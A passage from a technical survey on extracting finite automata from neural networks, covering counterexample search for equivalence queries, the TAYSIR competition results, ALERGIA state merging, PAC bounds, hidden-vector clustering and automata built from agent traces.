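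A row that is a linear combination of known rows does not need its own state, so with exact answers this test never requires more states than the test for proportional rows, and it may require far fewer. Kaznatcheev and Panangaden describe languages that can be recognized with n + 2 states when the weights are in the field with two elements, where 1 + 1 = 0, but that require at least 2^(n/2 − 2) states in an ordinary automaton, even a nondeterministic one.

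The one-letter mixture that a PFA can represent but a PDFA cannot shows how the tests differ. Its stopping probability falls from 0.625 towards 0.5 without repeating, so no two rows are proportional. But the row for aa equals 0.75 times the row for a minus 0.125 times the row for the empty prefix, and each later row is the same combination of the two rows before it.

| Condition for a new state | Two-state example | One-letter mixture |
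| --- | --- | --- |
| Row not proportional to a known row | 2 states, exact | never stops |
| Row linearly independent of known rows | 2 states, exact | 2 states, exact |
| Next-symbol probabilities differ by more than 0.1 | 2 states, exact | 3 states, error below 0.1 |
| Next-symbol probabilities fall in different tenths | 2 states, exact | 2 states, error below 0.1 |

The three states in the third line are again more than necessary, because a single state with stopping probability 0.56 would have been within 0.1 of the mixture after every prefix. The algorithm's first automaton does have one state, but it uses the empty prefix's stopping probability, 0.625, and fails after four a's, where the mixture's stopping probability is 0.515. The algorithm adds this counterexample, and the clustering then produces three states if it splits the rows at the middle of their range.

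The linear test gives the smallest exact automaton, but that automaton is a WFA, here with the negative weight −0.125. With a real network, small irregularities can make every new row linearly independent, so in practice this test needs a threshold too. Spectral extraction sets one by discarding small singular values. The tolerance of a PDFA algorithm is easier to choose because it is a difference between two next-symbol probabilities, whereas a singular value depends on the whole table.

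## Finding strings on which the automaton and the network disagree

A closed and consistent observation table guarantees only that the automaton matches the answers already in the table. The equivalence query has to catch errors on all other strings, and it also accounts for much of the algorithm's speed. Finding the smallest automaton that fits a fixed list of labelled strings is NP-hard, while L* with membership and equivalence queries takes polynomial time (*Extracting Moore Machines from Transformers using Queries and Counterexamples*, 2024).

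Comparing the network and the automaton on one string at a time can't prove that they agree on every string. Because equivalence is undecidable for some classes of network, extraction methods have to replace the equivalence query with a search for a string on which the two disagree. If the search finds none, the method accepts the automaton, and how far that automaton can be trusted depends on how likely the search was to find a disagreement if one existed.

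### Random strings

The simplest search draws strings at random and compares the two models on each. Suppose they disagree on at least a share ε of the strings, weighted by how often the test draws them. Each draw misses the disagreement with probability at most 1 − ε, so n independent draws all miss it with probability at most (1 − ε)^n. Keeping this below δ requires

n ≥ ln(1/δ) / ln(1/(1 − ε)) ≈ ln(1/δ) / ε.

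For ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05 this is 2.996/0.01005 ≈ 298.1, so if 299 strings all agree, we can be 95% confident that the error is below 1%. Raising the confidence to 99% takes 459 strings, and lowering the error bound to 0.1% at 95% confidence takes about 3,000.

A learner usually runs several such tests, one for each automaton it proposes, and each test adds to the risk of accepting a bad automaton. To keep the total risk within δ, the learner can allow a risk of δ/2 in the first test, δ/4 in the second and so on. The tenth test then needs 988 strings instead of 299.

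The test is attractive because these numbers do not depend on the size of the network or the alphabet. But ε is a share of the strings that the test draws, so an automaton can be wrong on rare strings and still pass. Only 0.04% of the strings that the two-state example generates have 20 or more symbols. An automaton that is wrong on all of these and right on all shorter strings passes the 299-string test 89% of the time.

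Uniform random strings include more long ones but rarely include those with a particular structure. Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2017), in *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples*, trained two networks to accept strings with balanced parentheses over an alphabet of 26 letters and the two parentheses. A uniform random string of six symbols has about a 1 in 480 million chance of being ((())). L* ran for 400 seconds with up to 1,000 random strings of each length as its equivalence query, and produced automata that handled nesting only to depth two for one network and depth three for the other. With a search guided by the hidden vectors instead, it produced automata that handled nesting to depth eight for both networks in the same time.

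### Tests built from the automaton

Conformance testing, a technique from software engineering, uses the proposed automaton to choose the test strings. For every state, the tester takes a string that leads there and extends it by each symbol in turn, which covers every transition.

Testing the automaton's transitions finds no new disagreements by itself if the test strings come from the observation table, because L* has already queried those strings to close the table. For example, when L* learns the language of strings whose number of a's is a multiple of three, its first automaton has two states, and the strings that test its transitions are a, b, aa and ab. The automaton classifies all four correctly, but adding one more a to aa gives aaa, which it misclassifies.

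The general version follows each transition with every string of up to k further symbols, and then with suffixes that tell the automaton's states apart. If the network behaves like an automaton with at most k more states than the proposed one, and it passes every test, the two are equivalent. But nobody knows the right k for a trained network, and the number of tests grows exponentially with k. An automaton with 1,000 states and 20 symbols has 20,000 transitions, so k = 2 requires about 8 million strings before adding the suffixes.

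Starting a few random walks from each state takes less computation. Unlike sampling from the network, it tests improbable states as often as probable ones. *Learning Finite State Models from Recurrent Neural Networks* (Muškardin, Aichernig and colleagues, 2022) combined automaton learning with conformance tests guided by the current model, and needed no access to the hidden vectors.

Coverage can also be measured on a model of the network's hidden vectors. *DeepCruiser* (2018) builds an abstract model from a recurrent network's hidden vectors and measures how many of the model's states and transitions a test set exercises. Tests built from the proposed automaton can visit every known state many times and still miss a distinction that the automaton lacks. Measuring coverage on the hidden vectors helps because they may already contain that distinction.

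### Comparing the automaton with regions of hidden vectors

The method that reached depth eight divides the space of hidden vectors into regions and treats each region as a state of a second automaton. It begins with a single region and follows the two automata in parallel, shortest strings first, looking for two kinds of conflict.

A string on which the proposed automaton and the network disagree is a counterexample. A conflict also occurs when two strings w1 and w2 reach the same region but different states of the proposed automaton. L* always proposes the smallest automaton that fits its table, so some suffix s leads to acceptance from one of these states and rejection from the other. The search runs w1s and w2s through the network. If the network and the proposed automaton disagree on either string, the search returns that string. If they agree on both, the region contains two vectors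 that behave differently, and a classifier splits the region in two.

Weiss and colleagues make the first split much finer, along up to ten dimensions at once, because the search otherwise tends to accept very small automata. Every counterexample is genuine, since the search checks each conflict against the network. But finding no conflict does not prove that the automaton and the network are equivalent.

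The search also exposed faults in the networks. One parentheses network classified all of its roughly 44,600 training strings correctly, yet the search found an unbalanced string that the network accepts. Another network, trained on simple email addresses, scored 100% on 40,000 training strings and 2,000 test strings, but within seconds the search found strings without an @ sign that the network accepts as addresses. Random testing found no counterexample in 400 seconds, apart from one that the researchers had supplied. A faithful automaton for such a network has to reproduce its faults too, and L* ran out of time before building one.

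### Regression from hidden vectors to configurations

A region can represent a state of a deterministic automaton, but a WFA's state after reading a string u is a vector, α · A_u, called its configuration. Because this vector can take infinitely many values, *Weighted Automata Extraction from Recurrent Neural Networks via Regression on State Spaces* (Okudono, Waga and colleagues, 2020) replaces the regions with a continuous function p that maps a hidden vector to a configuration.

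Their learner is Balle and Mohri's (2015) version of L* for WFAs, which adds a state when a row is linearly independent of the known rows. To tolerate noise, it ignores singular values below a threshold. The threshold starts high and is lowered whenever the search returns the same counterexample twice, since a repeat means that the counterexample had no effect the first time.

Let h(u) be the network's hidden vector after u. The equivalence query then works as follows.

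1. Put the empty string in a queue.
2. Take the string u with the highest priority. If the network's output and the WFA's output differ by at least e, return u as a counterexample.
3. Check p against the strings tested so far. If some tested string v has p(h(v)) close to p(h(u)) but far from v's actual configuration, fit p again by regression on all tested strings and u.
4. Count the tested strings, including u, whose predicted configurations are close to p(h(u)). If there are more than M, do not extend u.
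5. Otherwise, add uσ to the queue for every symbol σ. Its priority is the distance from p(h(u)) to the nearest predicted configuration of another tested string.
6. Repeat from step 2, and accept the WFA if the queue runs out.

Two configurations x and y of an n-state WFA count as close if Σ_i β_i² (x_i − y_i)² < e²/n, which ensures that the WFA's outputs for them differ by less than e. The search may never end if new predicted configurations keep falling far from earlier ones, so the search also accepts the WFA once the highest-priority string is longer than a limit, set to 20 symbols in the experiments.

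Whether the search finds an error can depend on M. Suppose the network computes the same values as the two-state example, and the proposed WFA has one state, with initial weight 0.2, final weight 1, and loops of weight 1 on a and 0.3 on b. This WFA gives the correct values for the empty string, a and b, but gives aa the value 0.2 instead of 0.02. Its configuration is a single number, which is 0.2 after both the empty string and a. Suppose also that p fits the configurations exactly and e = 0.05. With M = 1, the search does not extend a, because the empty string has the same configuration. It therefore never tests aa, and accepts the wrong automaton after checking five strings. With M = 2, it extends a and finds a counterexample.

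The network's hidden vector changes after a because the parity changes. But p maps hidden vectors to configurations of the current WFA, which has only one state and does not track parity. The regression can therefore hide the distinction that the search needs to detect. A larger M compensates by testing more of the strings that p maps to similar configurations.

### Results of the regression method

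Okudono and colleagues trained two-layer LSTMs to imitate random WFAs with 4 to 15 symbols, 10 to 20 states, and outputs between 0 and 1. Their baseline was the same learner with a breadth-first search, which checks strings in a fixed order and stops n strings past the last counterexample. The table gives averages for networks trained on uniformly random strings, with e = 0.05.

| Search | Mean squared error (× 10⁻⁴) | Time in seconds |
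| --- | --- | --- |
| Regression, M = 2 | 5.45 | 6,625 |
| Regression, M = 5 | 4.40 | 6,394 |
| Breadth-first, n = 500 | 15.9 | 1,778 |
| Breadth-first, n = 2,000 | 6.04 | 4,110 |
| Breadth-first, n = 5,000 | 4.21 | 6,549 |

Given the same running time, the guided search did no better than checking strings in order. Okudono and colleagues suggest that every string is informative when the training strings are uniform, so the number of strings tested matters more than which strings are chosen.

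They expected the regression to do better on a second set of networks, trained only on strings in which all copies of a symbol stand together, such as aabccc but not aaba. They found the regression with M = 2 the most accurate on these networks, and they suspect that a small M keeps the search away from strings unlike the training data, where the network's output is arbitrary. The margin is small, and any lead comes from one of the eight combinations of alphabet and automaton size. Over the other seven, the error averaged 6.2 for M = 2 and 6.1 for the longest breadth-first search, which took almost the same time.

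The extracted WFAs tended to be larger than the originals, averaging 38 states when the originals had 20 states and 15 symbols. They processed each string in 0.023 milliseconds, about 1,300 times faster than the networks, even though the networks ran on a GPU. The networks had only 50 units per layer, so much of this difference is presumably software overhead.

None of these networks was a language model. The search would have to compare next-symbol probabilities to work on a language model, because almost every complete text has a probability far below the tolerance of 0.05.

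Okudono and colleagues also tested the method on a function that no WFA can compute. Its inputs are strings of parentheses and digits. If the parentheses balance, the value is 1 − (1/2)^N, where N is the nesting depth, and otherwise it is 0. For example, ((3)(7)) has the value 3/4. The function's Hankel matrix has infinite rank because, in the rows for one or more opening parentheses and the columns for one or more closing ones, an entry is nonzero exactly when the numbers of opening and closing parentheses match.

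With M = 5, the method extracted a three-state WFA that handles nesting to depth one. Its published weights give `()` a value of about 0.499, where the correct value is 0.5, and give zero to unbalanced strings such as `)`. But they also give zero to `(())`, where the correct value is 0.75. With M = 15, the extracted WFA has six states and is correct to depth two. In both automata the ten digits have nearly identical matrices, which is correct because the function ignores digits.

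Okudono and colleagues consider the depth limit unavoidable for WFAs. Some limit is unavoidable, but it need not be depth one. The search with M = 5 apparently missed (()), a four-symbol string that a breadth-first search would reach within its first 22,621 strings.

In *Extracting Weighted Finite Automata from RNNs via iterative partitioning and spectral learning* (2025), Wickramasinghe, Howe and Daviaud proposed returning to regions of hidden vectors and combining them with spectral extraction. When the WFA and the region model disagree on a string, the algorithm checks both against the network's output. If the WFA is wrong, the algorithm adds the string's prefixes and suffixes to the basis of the Hankel matrix. If the region model is wrong, it divides the regions further. Counterexamples would thus extend an incomplete basis, whereas plain spectral extraction chooses the basis in advance.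 They had not yet implemented or tested the algorithm. Hidden vectors in the same region usually have slightly different outputs, so the result will depend heavily on the tolerance for these differences.

### The TAYSIR competition

The 2023 TAYSIR competition compared extraction methods on the same networks. Eyraud, Lambert and colleagues (2023), in *TAYSIR Competition*, report that more than 40 teams registered but only seven submitted a model. One track used networks that accept or reject strings, and the other used ten language models trained on data from the PAutomaC and SPiCe competitions. Nine were recurrent networks and one was a transformer with eight blocks. Participants received the validation data and the networks, with access to the hidden vectors. The organisers left out networks on which their own simple baselines did well.

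A submission could be any program that assigns probabilities to complete strings. With the scaling factor given in TAYSIR's *User Manual* (2023), its score, where lower is better, was

½ · 10⁶ · (mean squared error) + ¼ · (memory relative to the network's) + ¼ · (CPU time relative to the network's).

*Testing-based Black-box Extraction of Simple Models from RNNs and Transformers* (Muškardin, Tappler and Aichernig, 2023) describes the winning team's method. The team used L* or a related algorithm by Kearns and Vazirani, and replaced equivalence queries with conformance tests and the validation strings. Since these algorithms need a finite set of outputs, the team sorted the network's probabilities for the validation strings, cut the list into 10 to 200 groups of equal size, and represented each group by its mean. It rounded any other probability to the nearest mean. The result is a Moore machine,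 a deterministic automaton in which each state has one output value.

Such a machine is not a PDFA, because it stores the probabilities of whole strings instead of multiplying next-symbol probabilities. In the two-state example, the probabilities of the empty string, a, b, aa, ab and aaa form three groups with means 0.02, 0.07 and 0.2. The smallest Moore machine with these outputs has five states, one of which gives 0.02 to every string except the empty string, a, b, ab and ba. The values therefore add up to infinity over all strings, and the machine does not track parity in long strings. It predicts the six listed probabilities well but supports none of the exact calculations that a PDFA allows.

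The runner-up, Neural-Checker, did extract PDFAs. *Results of Neural-Checker Toolbox in Taysir 2023 Competition* (Mayr, Yovine and colleagues, 2023) describes a version of L* that rounds next-symbol probabilities to between 10 and 100,000 intervals. Its equivalence query was a random test with ε = δ = 0.01, for which the formula above gives 459 strings. The team tried several distributions for the test strings, and usually did best by taking lengths from the validation data and choosing symbols uniformly at random. None of the ten submitted PDFAs passed the test. The algorithm stopped at a time limit and built each automaton from the unfinished table. Runs of several hours gave worse results than runs of 4 to 37 minutes.

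The table gives the number of states and the mean squared error multiplied by a million. The baseline is spectral extraction.

| Training data, network | Winners: states | Winners: error | Neural-Checker: states | Neural-Checker: error | Baseline: error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PAutomaC 18, GRU | 866 | 0.156 | 14 | 0.377 | 0.573 |
| PAutomaC 23, LSTM | 131 | 0.001 | 32 | 0.009 | 0.310 |
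| PAutomaC 47, LSTM | 110 | < 0.001 | 5 | < 0.001 | 0.137 |
| SPiCe 1, GRU | 105 | < 0.001 | 7 | < 0.001 | 0.461 |
| SPiCe 4 (language), LSTM | 123 | < 0.001 | 8 | < 0.001 | 0.498 |
| PAutomaC 18, simple recurrent | 318 | 0.197 | 17 | 0.454 | 0.650 |
| SPiCe 10 (biology), simple recurrent | 170 | 0 | 5 | 0 | 0.144 |
| SPiCe 6 (software), simple recurrent | 162 | 0.012 | 4 | 0.005 | 0.254 |
| SPiCe 10 (biology), GRU | 55 | 0 | 39 | 0 | 0.157 |
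| SPiCe 4 (language), transformer | 1,412 | 0.144 | 218 | 0.183 | 0.200 |

Eyraud and colleagues say the winners came first on every problem in this track, but in their detailed results Neural-Checker came first on the software problem, where it used only four states.

The scoring mostly rewarded speed and small errors on a few probable strings. On five of the ten problems, accuracy contributed less than 0.1% of the winners' score. On SPiCe 1, Neural-Checker had the smaller error but lost because its automaton took about twice as much CPU time. For one of the biology networks, Neural-Checker's five-state PDFA differed from the network by about 10⁻²⁰ on a typical validation string. The network's probabilities were presumably about that small, in which case a program that always returns zero would have matched the network just as well.

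The memory term also did little to reward automata with few states. The software that ran the submissions used about 120 megabytes even for an empty model, whereas a 1,000-state automaton over ten symbols takes 37 kilobytes, according to Muškardin and colleagues. The overhead also varied with library versions, which the organisers acknowledge made the measure less useful.

The extracted automaton can depend a lot on the search, as it did for an LSTM over 64 symbols from the other track. Mayr and colleagues tested this network with random strings of 22 symbols and accepted a two-state automaton. Muškardin and colleagues extracted 18 states from the same network, and stronger tests then found many more counterexamples, which made the automaton much larger. On the competition's test set, the two-state automaton was wrong on 0.001% of the strings and the 18-state one on 0.002%.

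## Merging states from samples and clustering hidden vectors

State merging and clustering are older than query learning and need no search for counterexamples. State merging takes strings that the network generated and merges prefixes whose continuations are similar. Clustering records the network's hidden vector after each prefix and merges prefixes whose vectors are close. Both methods work from a fixed body of text, so they can't correct a wrong grouping later, and their results depend on the amount of text.

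### Merging the nodes of a prefix tree

State merging first arranges the sampled strings in a prefix tree, which has one node for every prefix in the sample. Each node stores how many strings reach it, how many stop there and how many continue with each symbol. If every count equals its expected value, the top of the tree for 1,000 strings from the two-state example looks like this.

| Node | Strings reaching it | Continue with a | Continue with b | Stop |
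| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| empty | 1,000 | 500 | 300 | 200 |
| a | 500 | 100 | 200 | 200 |
| b | 300 | 150 | 90 | 60 |
| aa | 100 | 50 | 30 | 20 |
| ab | 200 | 40 | 80 | 80 |

The tree reproduces the sample but gives probability zero to every string outside it. Merging nodes creates loops, which extend the automaton to new strings. Most current tools choose the merges by the "red-blue" procedure, which *Extending AALpy with Passive Learning* (von Berg and Aichernig, 2025) describes. Red nodes are those the algorithm has accepted as distinct states, and at first only the root is red. Blue nodes are the children of red nodes. The algorithm merges a blue node with a red node if the two are compatible, and turns the blue node red if it is compatible with none. It stops when every node is red.

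One merge usually forces others. If both nodes have an arrow labelled a, the merged node can keep only one such arrow, so the two destinations have to merge as well, and so on down the tree. This process is called folding, and it sums the counts of the nodes it combines.

The algorithms differ mainly in their test of compatibility. ALERGIA, which Rafael Carrasco and José Oncina published in 1994, treats each count as a sample from an unknown probability. Suppose n1 strings reach the first node and f1 of them stop there, and n2 and f2 are the same counts for the second node. ALERGIA considers the stop rates different if

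|f1/n1 − f2/n2| > √(½ ln(2/α)) · (1/√n1 + 1/√n2).

The right-hand side is the sum of the margins that Hoeffding's inequality gives for the two rates at confidence 1 − α. ALERGIA applies the same test to the rate of each symbol, and then to each pair of children reached by the same symbol. If a single test fails anywhere below the two nodes, ALERGIA does not merge them.

At α = 0.05 the first factor is 1.358. For the root and the node a, the bound is 1.358 × (1/√1000 + 1/√500) ≈ 0.104. Their stop rates, 0.2 and 0.4, differ by more than that, so a becomes a second state. The node b has the same rates as the root and merges with it, so the arrow b becomes a loop. Then aa merges with the root and ab with a. The result is the original automaton. Its probabilities are estimated from about 1,875 observations in q0 and 1,562 in q1, because folding pools counts from across the tree.

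With 100 strings, the bound rises to about 0.33. The stop rates still differ by 0.2 and the rates of a by 0.3, so neither difference is large enough, and ALERGIA wrongly merges the two nodes. Everything collapses into a single state, whose KL divergence from the source is at least 0.183 nats per string. (This holds for the expected counts. In somewhat more than a third of samples this small, chance makes the difference in the rate of a large enough to keep the nodes apart.)

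In small samples, ALERGIA's typical error is to merge states that should stay separate, because Hoeffding's inequality holds for any probability and its bound is therefore wide. If two nodes both have a true stop rate of 0.2, the bound of 0.104 for 1,000 strings is nearly five standard deviations of the difference between their observed rates, so ALERGIA almost never separates such nodes at the top of the tree by chance.

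Very large samples cause the opposite error. With a million strings, the bound for the root and aa is below 0.006. If the network's stop probability after aa is 0.206 instead of 0.2, ALERGIA will usually add a third state for this negligible difference. This may be why it returned 47 states for the four-state parity source in Weiss and colleagues' 2019 experiments. Their own algorithm uses a tolerance that doesn't depend on the amount of data.

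### Using the network's probabilities instead of counts

To generate a string, a network computes a full next-symbol distribution at every step and draws one symbol from it, but the prefix tree records only the drawn symbol. Generating 1,000 strings from the two-state example requires computing about 3,438 distributions, and two of them are enough to distinguish the root from node a.

Anyone with access to these distributions can store them at the nodes and replace the significance test with a fixed tolerance. The sampled strings still help in choosing prefixes that the network is likely to produce. With these changes, the method is close to query learning of PDFAs. Baumgartner and Verwer's tree of string probabilities is one version of this method.

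Exact probabilities remove only the sampling noise. The problems of grouping by a tolerance remain, and prefixes missing from the tree are still untested.

### How much data guarantees success

*Learning deterministic regular grammars from stochastic samples in polynomial time* (Carrasco and Oncina, 1999) shows that algorithms of this kind can identify the structure of the smallest automaton that generates the sampled distribution, in time that grows linearly with the sample size. The guarantee holds in the limit of infinite data, so it can't be used to work out how many strings to draw.

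Clark and Thollard (2004), in *PAC-learnability of Probabilistic Deterministic Finite State Automata*, give a finite bound. Their "probably approximately correct" (PAC) criterion requires that, for any ε and δ, the learned PDFA has a KL divergence below ε from the source with probability greater than 1 − δ, and that the data and computing time grow only polynomially as the problem gets harder. Their bound depends on the number of states n, the size of the alphabet, and two other quantities.

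- L is an upper bound on the expected length of the strings generated from any state.
- μ measures how distinguishable the states are. Two states are μ-distinguishable if, for some string s, the probabilities of generating exactly s from the two states differ by at least μ. Every pair of states must meet this condition.

In the two-state example, μ is 0.2 because the empty string has probability 0.2 from q0 and 0.4 from q1, and no other string's probability differs more between the two states. The expected string length is greatest from q0, at 2.4375 symbols.

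Their algorithm compares the whole remainders of strings, whereas ALERGIA compares next symbols. In each round, it draws a fresh sample and collects, for every candidate node, the remainders of the strings that pass through it. Once a candidate has enough remainders, the algorithm merges it with an existing state if no remainder's frequency differs by more than μ/2 between the two. Otherwise the candidate becomes a new state. A single catch-all state represents all candidates too rare to collect enough remainders, and a small minimum probability for every symbol keeps the KL divergence finite.

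The bound is polynomial but very large. For the two-state example with L = 2.5, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, it requires about 8 × 10¹⁹ strings in each round. Nearly all of these are needed for the worst-case guarantee on the KL divergence, since telling the states apart requires only about 2,600 remainders per node. The ALERGIA calculation suggests that 1,000 strings are normally enough.

Some condition like μ is unavoidable, however. Clark and Thollard cite a 1994 result by Kearns and colleagues that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, no efficient algorithm can learn all PDFAs over two letters from samples. The hard cases correspond to noisy parity, where a PDFA emits n random bits and then one more bit that usually equals the parity of a secret subset of the first n. Each complete string has a probability of around 2⁻ⁿ, so μ is exponentially small and a bound polynomial in 1/μ is exponential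 in n. A network that had learned this distribution would still be easy to extract by queries. Flipping the bits of a prefix one at a time and checking whether the prediction for the last bit changes reveals the subset in n + 1 next-symbol queries.

The bound on length deals with rare states that last a long time. Suppose one string in a million enters a state that loops for a million steps on average. A sample of 10,000 strings will almost certainly miss this state, but the state accounts for an average of one prediction per string, so errors there can add a lot to the KL divergence. Clark and Thollard conjectured that the total variation distance would not require this bound, because strings with little total probability can contribute only a little to it. Palmer and Goldberg obtained simpler algorithms and stronger results using this distance in *PAC-learnability of Probabilistic Deterministic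 Finite State Automata in terms of Variation Distance* (2007).

These guarantees are of little use for natural language. If no complete continuation of a text has a probability above 10⁻⁶, then μ is at most 10⁻⁶, and the merge test alone needs more than 10¹³ remainders per node. The theorem also assumes that a PDFA generated the strings, which is rarely true when they come from a trained network.

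### Merging tools

Von Berg and Aichernig added a generalized state-merging implementation to AALpy, an open-source Python library. It reduces a state-merging algorithm to two functions, one that decides whether two nodes are compatible and one that scores the possible merges. ALERGIA needs only the compatibility function. Evidence-driven state merging (EDSM) also uses the scoring function and prefers the merge that passed the most comparisons. Von Berg and Aichernig say that FlexFringe, a C++ program built on the same red-blue procedure, has more options but is harder to use for systems with inputs and outputs. FlexFringe can attach arbitrary data to each state and use them in the tests, which is one way to store a network's next-symbol distributions.

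AALpy was six to seven times slower than LearnLib, a Java library, on a standard set of problems. It still learned automata with well over a thousand states from several hundred thousand strings in a few minutes on a laptop.

Von Berg and Aichernig also compared several tests on a small sample of 200 random traces, each 10 to 20 steps long, from a car alarm that fails to register a closing door 10% of the time when the car is locked. A version of ALERGIA for systems with inputs and outputs learned a model with one state too few because it merged too readily. When they combined it with EDSM scores and tested each merge on the merged states instead of the original tree, the only remaining mistake was that the model merged the faulty armed state with the working one, which hides how to reproduce the fault. Testing on merged states uses more data in each comparison, but the counts are no longer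 independent, so α can no longer be interpreted as an error rate.

Another variant used prior knowledge to get the same result. It did not allow merges between nodes that differ in the parity of lock actions or of door actions, since these parities determine whether the car is locked and whether it is open. Someone who suspects that a language model tracks a particular property can restrict merges in the same way, but this risks building the expected answer into the automaton.

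State merging has performed less well on neural language models. In the comparison by Weiss and colleagues, ALERGIA had the highest average error of four methods on the networks trained on SPiCe data. A better way of scoring merges might help, but it cannot provide counts that are missing from the sample.

### Clustering hidden vectors

Clustering takes the grouping from inside the network. The procedure for a recurrent language model has four steps.

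1. Run the network on a body of text and save the hidden vector and the next-symbol distribution after every prefix.
2. Divide the vectors into K clusters, usually by k-means, which places K centres so that the vectors are close to their nearest centre on average. Each cluster becomes a state.
3. For each cluster i and symbol σ, count how often the network moves to each cluster j on reading σ.
4. Average the next-symbol distributions in cluster i. The weight of the arrow from i to j labelled σ is the average probability of σ times the share of moves that went to j.

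The result is a PFA, provided every state can reach a stop. It is usually not deterministic, because two vectors in the same cluster may move to different clusters on the same symbol.

Suppose the hidden vectors of a network that computes the two-state example lie near two points, one for an even and one for an odd number of a's. With K = 2, clustering recovers the example, and with K = 1 it gives the best one-state automaton. With K = 4 it produces duplicate states, which barely affect the predictions but make the automaton harder to read. A real network's vectors need not form such clear groups. K-means also uses only the distances between vectors, so it may separate vectors that lead to the same predictions, or join vectors that differ slightly in a direction that affects the predictions. The regression method of Okudono and colleagues avoids hard clusters by mapping hidden vectors continuously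 to WFA configurations.

### Lecorvé and Motlicek's conversion for speech recognition

The speech recognition application in *Conversion of Recurrent Neural Network Language Models to Weighted Finite State Transducers* (Lecorvé and Motlicek, 2012) required a finite number of states. A speech recogniser searches a huge graph of possible word sequences, which is practical only if different histories can share a state. Developers therefore used recurrent networks only to rescore candidates that a simpler model had proposed, so any good candidate the simpler model missed was lost.

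In their automaton, a state consists of the last word and the cluster of the hidden vector that summarises the earlier words. They started the network from the centre of a cluster, read off the next-word distribution, and looked up the cluster of the new hidden vector, rather than counting transitions. This gives exactly one destination for each word, even for combinations that never occur in the text.

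With 10,000 words and 1,024 clusters, there are about 10 million possible states, each with 10,000 outgoing transitions. Lecorvé and Motlicek kept a transition only if it carried enough probability and a simpler state would have predicted the word poorly. All other words go through a back-off state, which ignores the cluster, and if necessary through a second one, which also ignores the last word. In one setting with 1,024 clusters, this pruning removed 99.986% of the transitions.

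On newspaper text, the perplexity of the unpruned automaton fell as K increased but never reached the network's 124. Word-based n-gram models had perplexities of 186 for pairs of words and 141 for sequences of five or more. After pruning, a large K made the results worse because each cluster was less probable, so fewer of its arrows passed the threshold.

They also tested a pruned automaton with 512 clusters on recorded meetings. Its perplexity was 127, compared with 162 for a bigram model of about the same size and 93 for the network. The gap to the network is 0.31 nats per word, so at that rate the automaton gives a 20-word sentence about 1/500 of the probability that the network does. The recogniser's word error rate changed much less.

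| Rescoring of the candidates | Word pairs | Automaton from the network |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 47.8% | 47.3% |
| Four-word model | 45.2% | 45.0% |
| Recurrent network | 42.9% | 43.2% |

The automaton helped most when no further processing followed it, and rescoring with the network reversed its advantage. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the automaton, since the word-pair model was derived from about a billion words of text and the network was trained on only 26.5 million. Still, in this test the conversion failed in its purpose of finding good sentences that the old pipeline missed.

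### Missing transitions in natural language

Wei, Zhang and Sun (2022) explain in *Extracting Weighted Finite Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks for Natural Languages* that counting transitions is a problem when the alphabet consists of words, because many words are rare. Word frequencies roughly follow Zipf's law, by which the i-th most common word has a frequency proportional to 1/i. In a text of N words, m of them distinct, the median word then occurs about 2N/(m ln m) times. Their data set of news titles has 205,927 words, 20,317 of them distinct, so the median is about 2. With 40 clusters, half of the distinct words therefore have a 40-by-40 transition matrix with at least 38 empty rows.

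Wei and colleagues used two LSTMs that classify text rather than generate it. One sorted news titles into seven categories, and the other labelled Wikipedia comments as toxic or not. The researchers clustered the probabilities that the network gives to the labels after each word, not the hidden vectors. The extracted WFA reads a text and outputs a probability for each label, so it has no next-word distribution.

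They fill an empty row using the other states' transitions on the same word. With probability β the automaton follows the average of those transitions, weighting a state at distance d by e⁻ᵈ, and with probability 1 − β it stays where it is. In their example, a word has been seen in two of three states, with counts (1, 3, 0) and (1, 1, 0), and the first state has twice the weight of the second. The weighted sum is (3, 7, 0), or (0.3, 0.7, 0) as probabilities. With β = 0.5, the third state's missing row becomes (0.15, 0.35, 0.5).

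The distance between two probability distributions is at most √2, so the nearest state has at most about four times the weight of the farthest. The filled row is therefore close to an unweighted average of the word's observed transitions from other states. For a word seen only twice, this method copies one or two observed transitions into every state.

As a second adjustment, Wei and colleagues lengthened the automaton's memory by replacing each matrix E with αI + (1 − α)E, so that the automaton ignores each word with probability α. They also created more text by replacing words with synonyms or with a marker for unknown words. The table gives results from *Weighted Automata Extraction and Explanation of Recurrent Neural Networks* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2023). It shows how often the automaton chose the same label as the network, and the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric variant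 of the KL divergence that is never above 0.69 nats.

| Method | News: same label | News: divergence | Toxic: same label | Toxic: divergence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Empty rows set to zero | 26% | 0.25 | 57% | 0.09 |
| Empty rows uniform | 60% | 0.21 | 86% | 0.06 |
| Empty rows from other states | 80% | 0.10 | 91% | 0.02 |
| … with longer memory | 82% | 0.13 | 92% | 0.03 |
| … and additional text | 84% | 0.12 | 94% | 0.02 |

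Filling the rows accounts for most of the gain. If they are left as zeros, one unfamiliar word can reduce all the weights to zero, and the result on the toxic comments dataset, where half the comments are toxic, is barely better than guessing. The longer memory improves the choice of label but worsens the probabilities, because the automaton reacts less to each word. Leaving it out is therefore better when the goal is a faithful distribution.

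The 2023 paper also uses the matrices to explain the network. It treats each word's matrix as a description of how the word affects the predictions, and compares words by their matrices. For half of the vocabulary, however, the matrix comes mostly from the filling rule.

It is unclear how much of this carries over to language models. Seven label probabilities are easy to cluster, but a next-word distribution over the same vocabulary has 20,317 entries and changes with nearly every word. Clustering outputs also merges prefixes that have the same current prediction even if their later predictions differ. PDFA query learning prevents this by adding columns to its table.

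### Automata from agent traces

A coarser alphabet makes the problem much easier. *Automata from Agent Traces* (Cho, Cardenoso Fernandez and colleagues, August 2026) extracts automata from the records of agents, systems in which a large language model carries out a task step by step by calling tools. It reduces each message to one symbol, such as the name of the tool, so a long record becomes a short sequence like search, edit, search, execute. The twelve public data sets it uses have 6 to 42 symbols each.

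The method builds a prefix tree and, without any test, merges all nodes that the same symbol leads to. The number of states is therefore always the number of symbols plus one, here 7 to 43. ALERGIA produced between 1 and 6 times as many on the same data. On web browsing records, for example, it produced 149 states instead of 25.

The last action alone determines the state, so the automaton is equivalent to a bigram model, as Cho and colleagues acknowledge. Its small size follows from the alphabet and the merging rule, and is not a discovery about agents. Applied to the two-state example, the rule gives three states (the start, after a, and after b), none of which tracks parity. The KL divergence is 0.116 nats per string, higher than that of the correct automaton, which has only two states.

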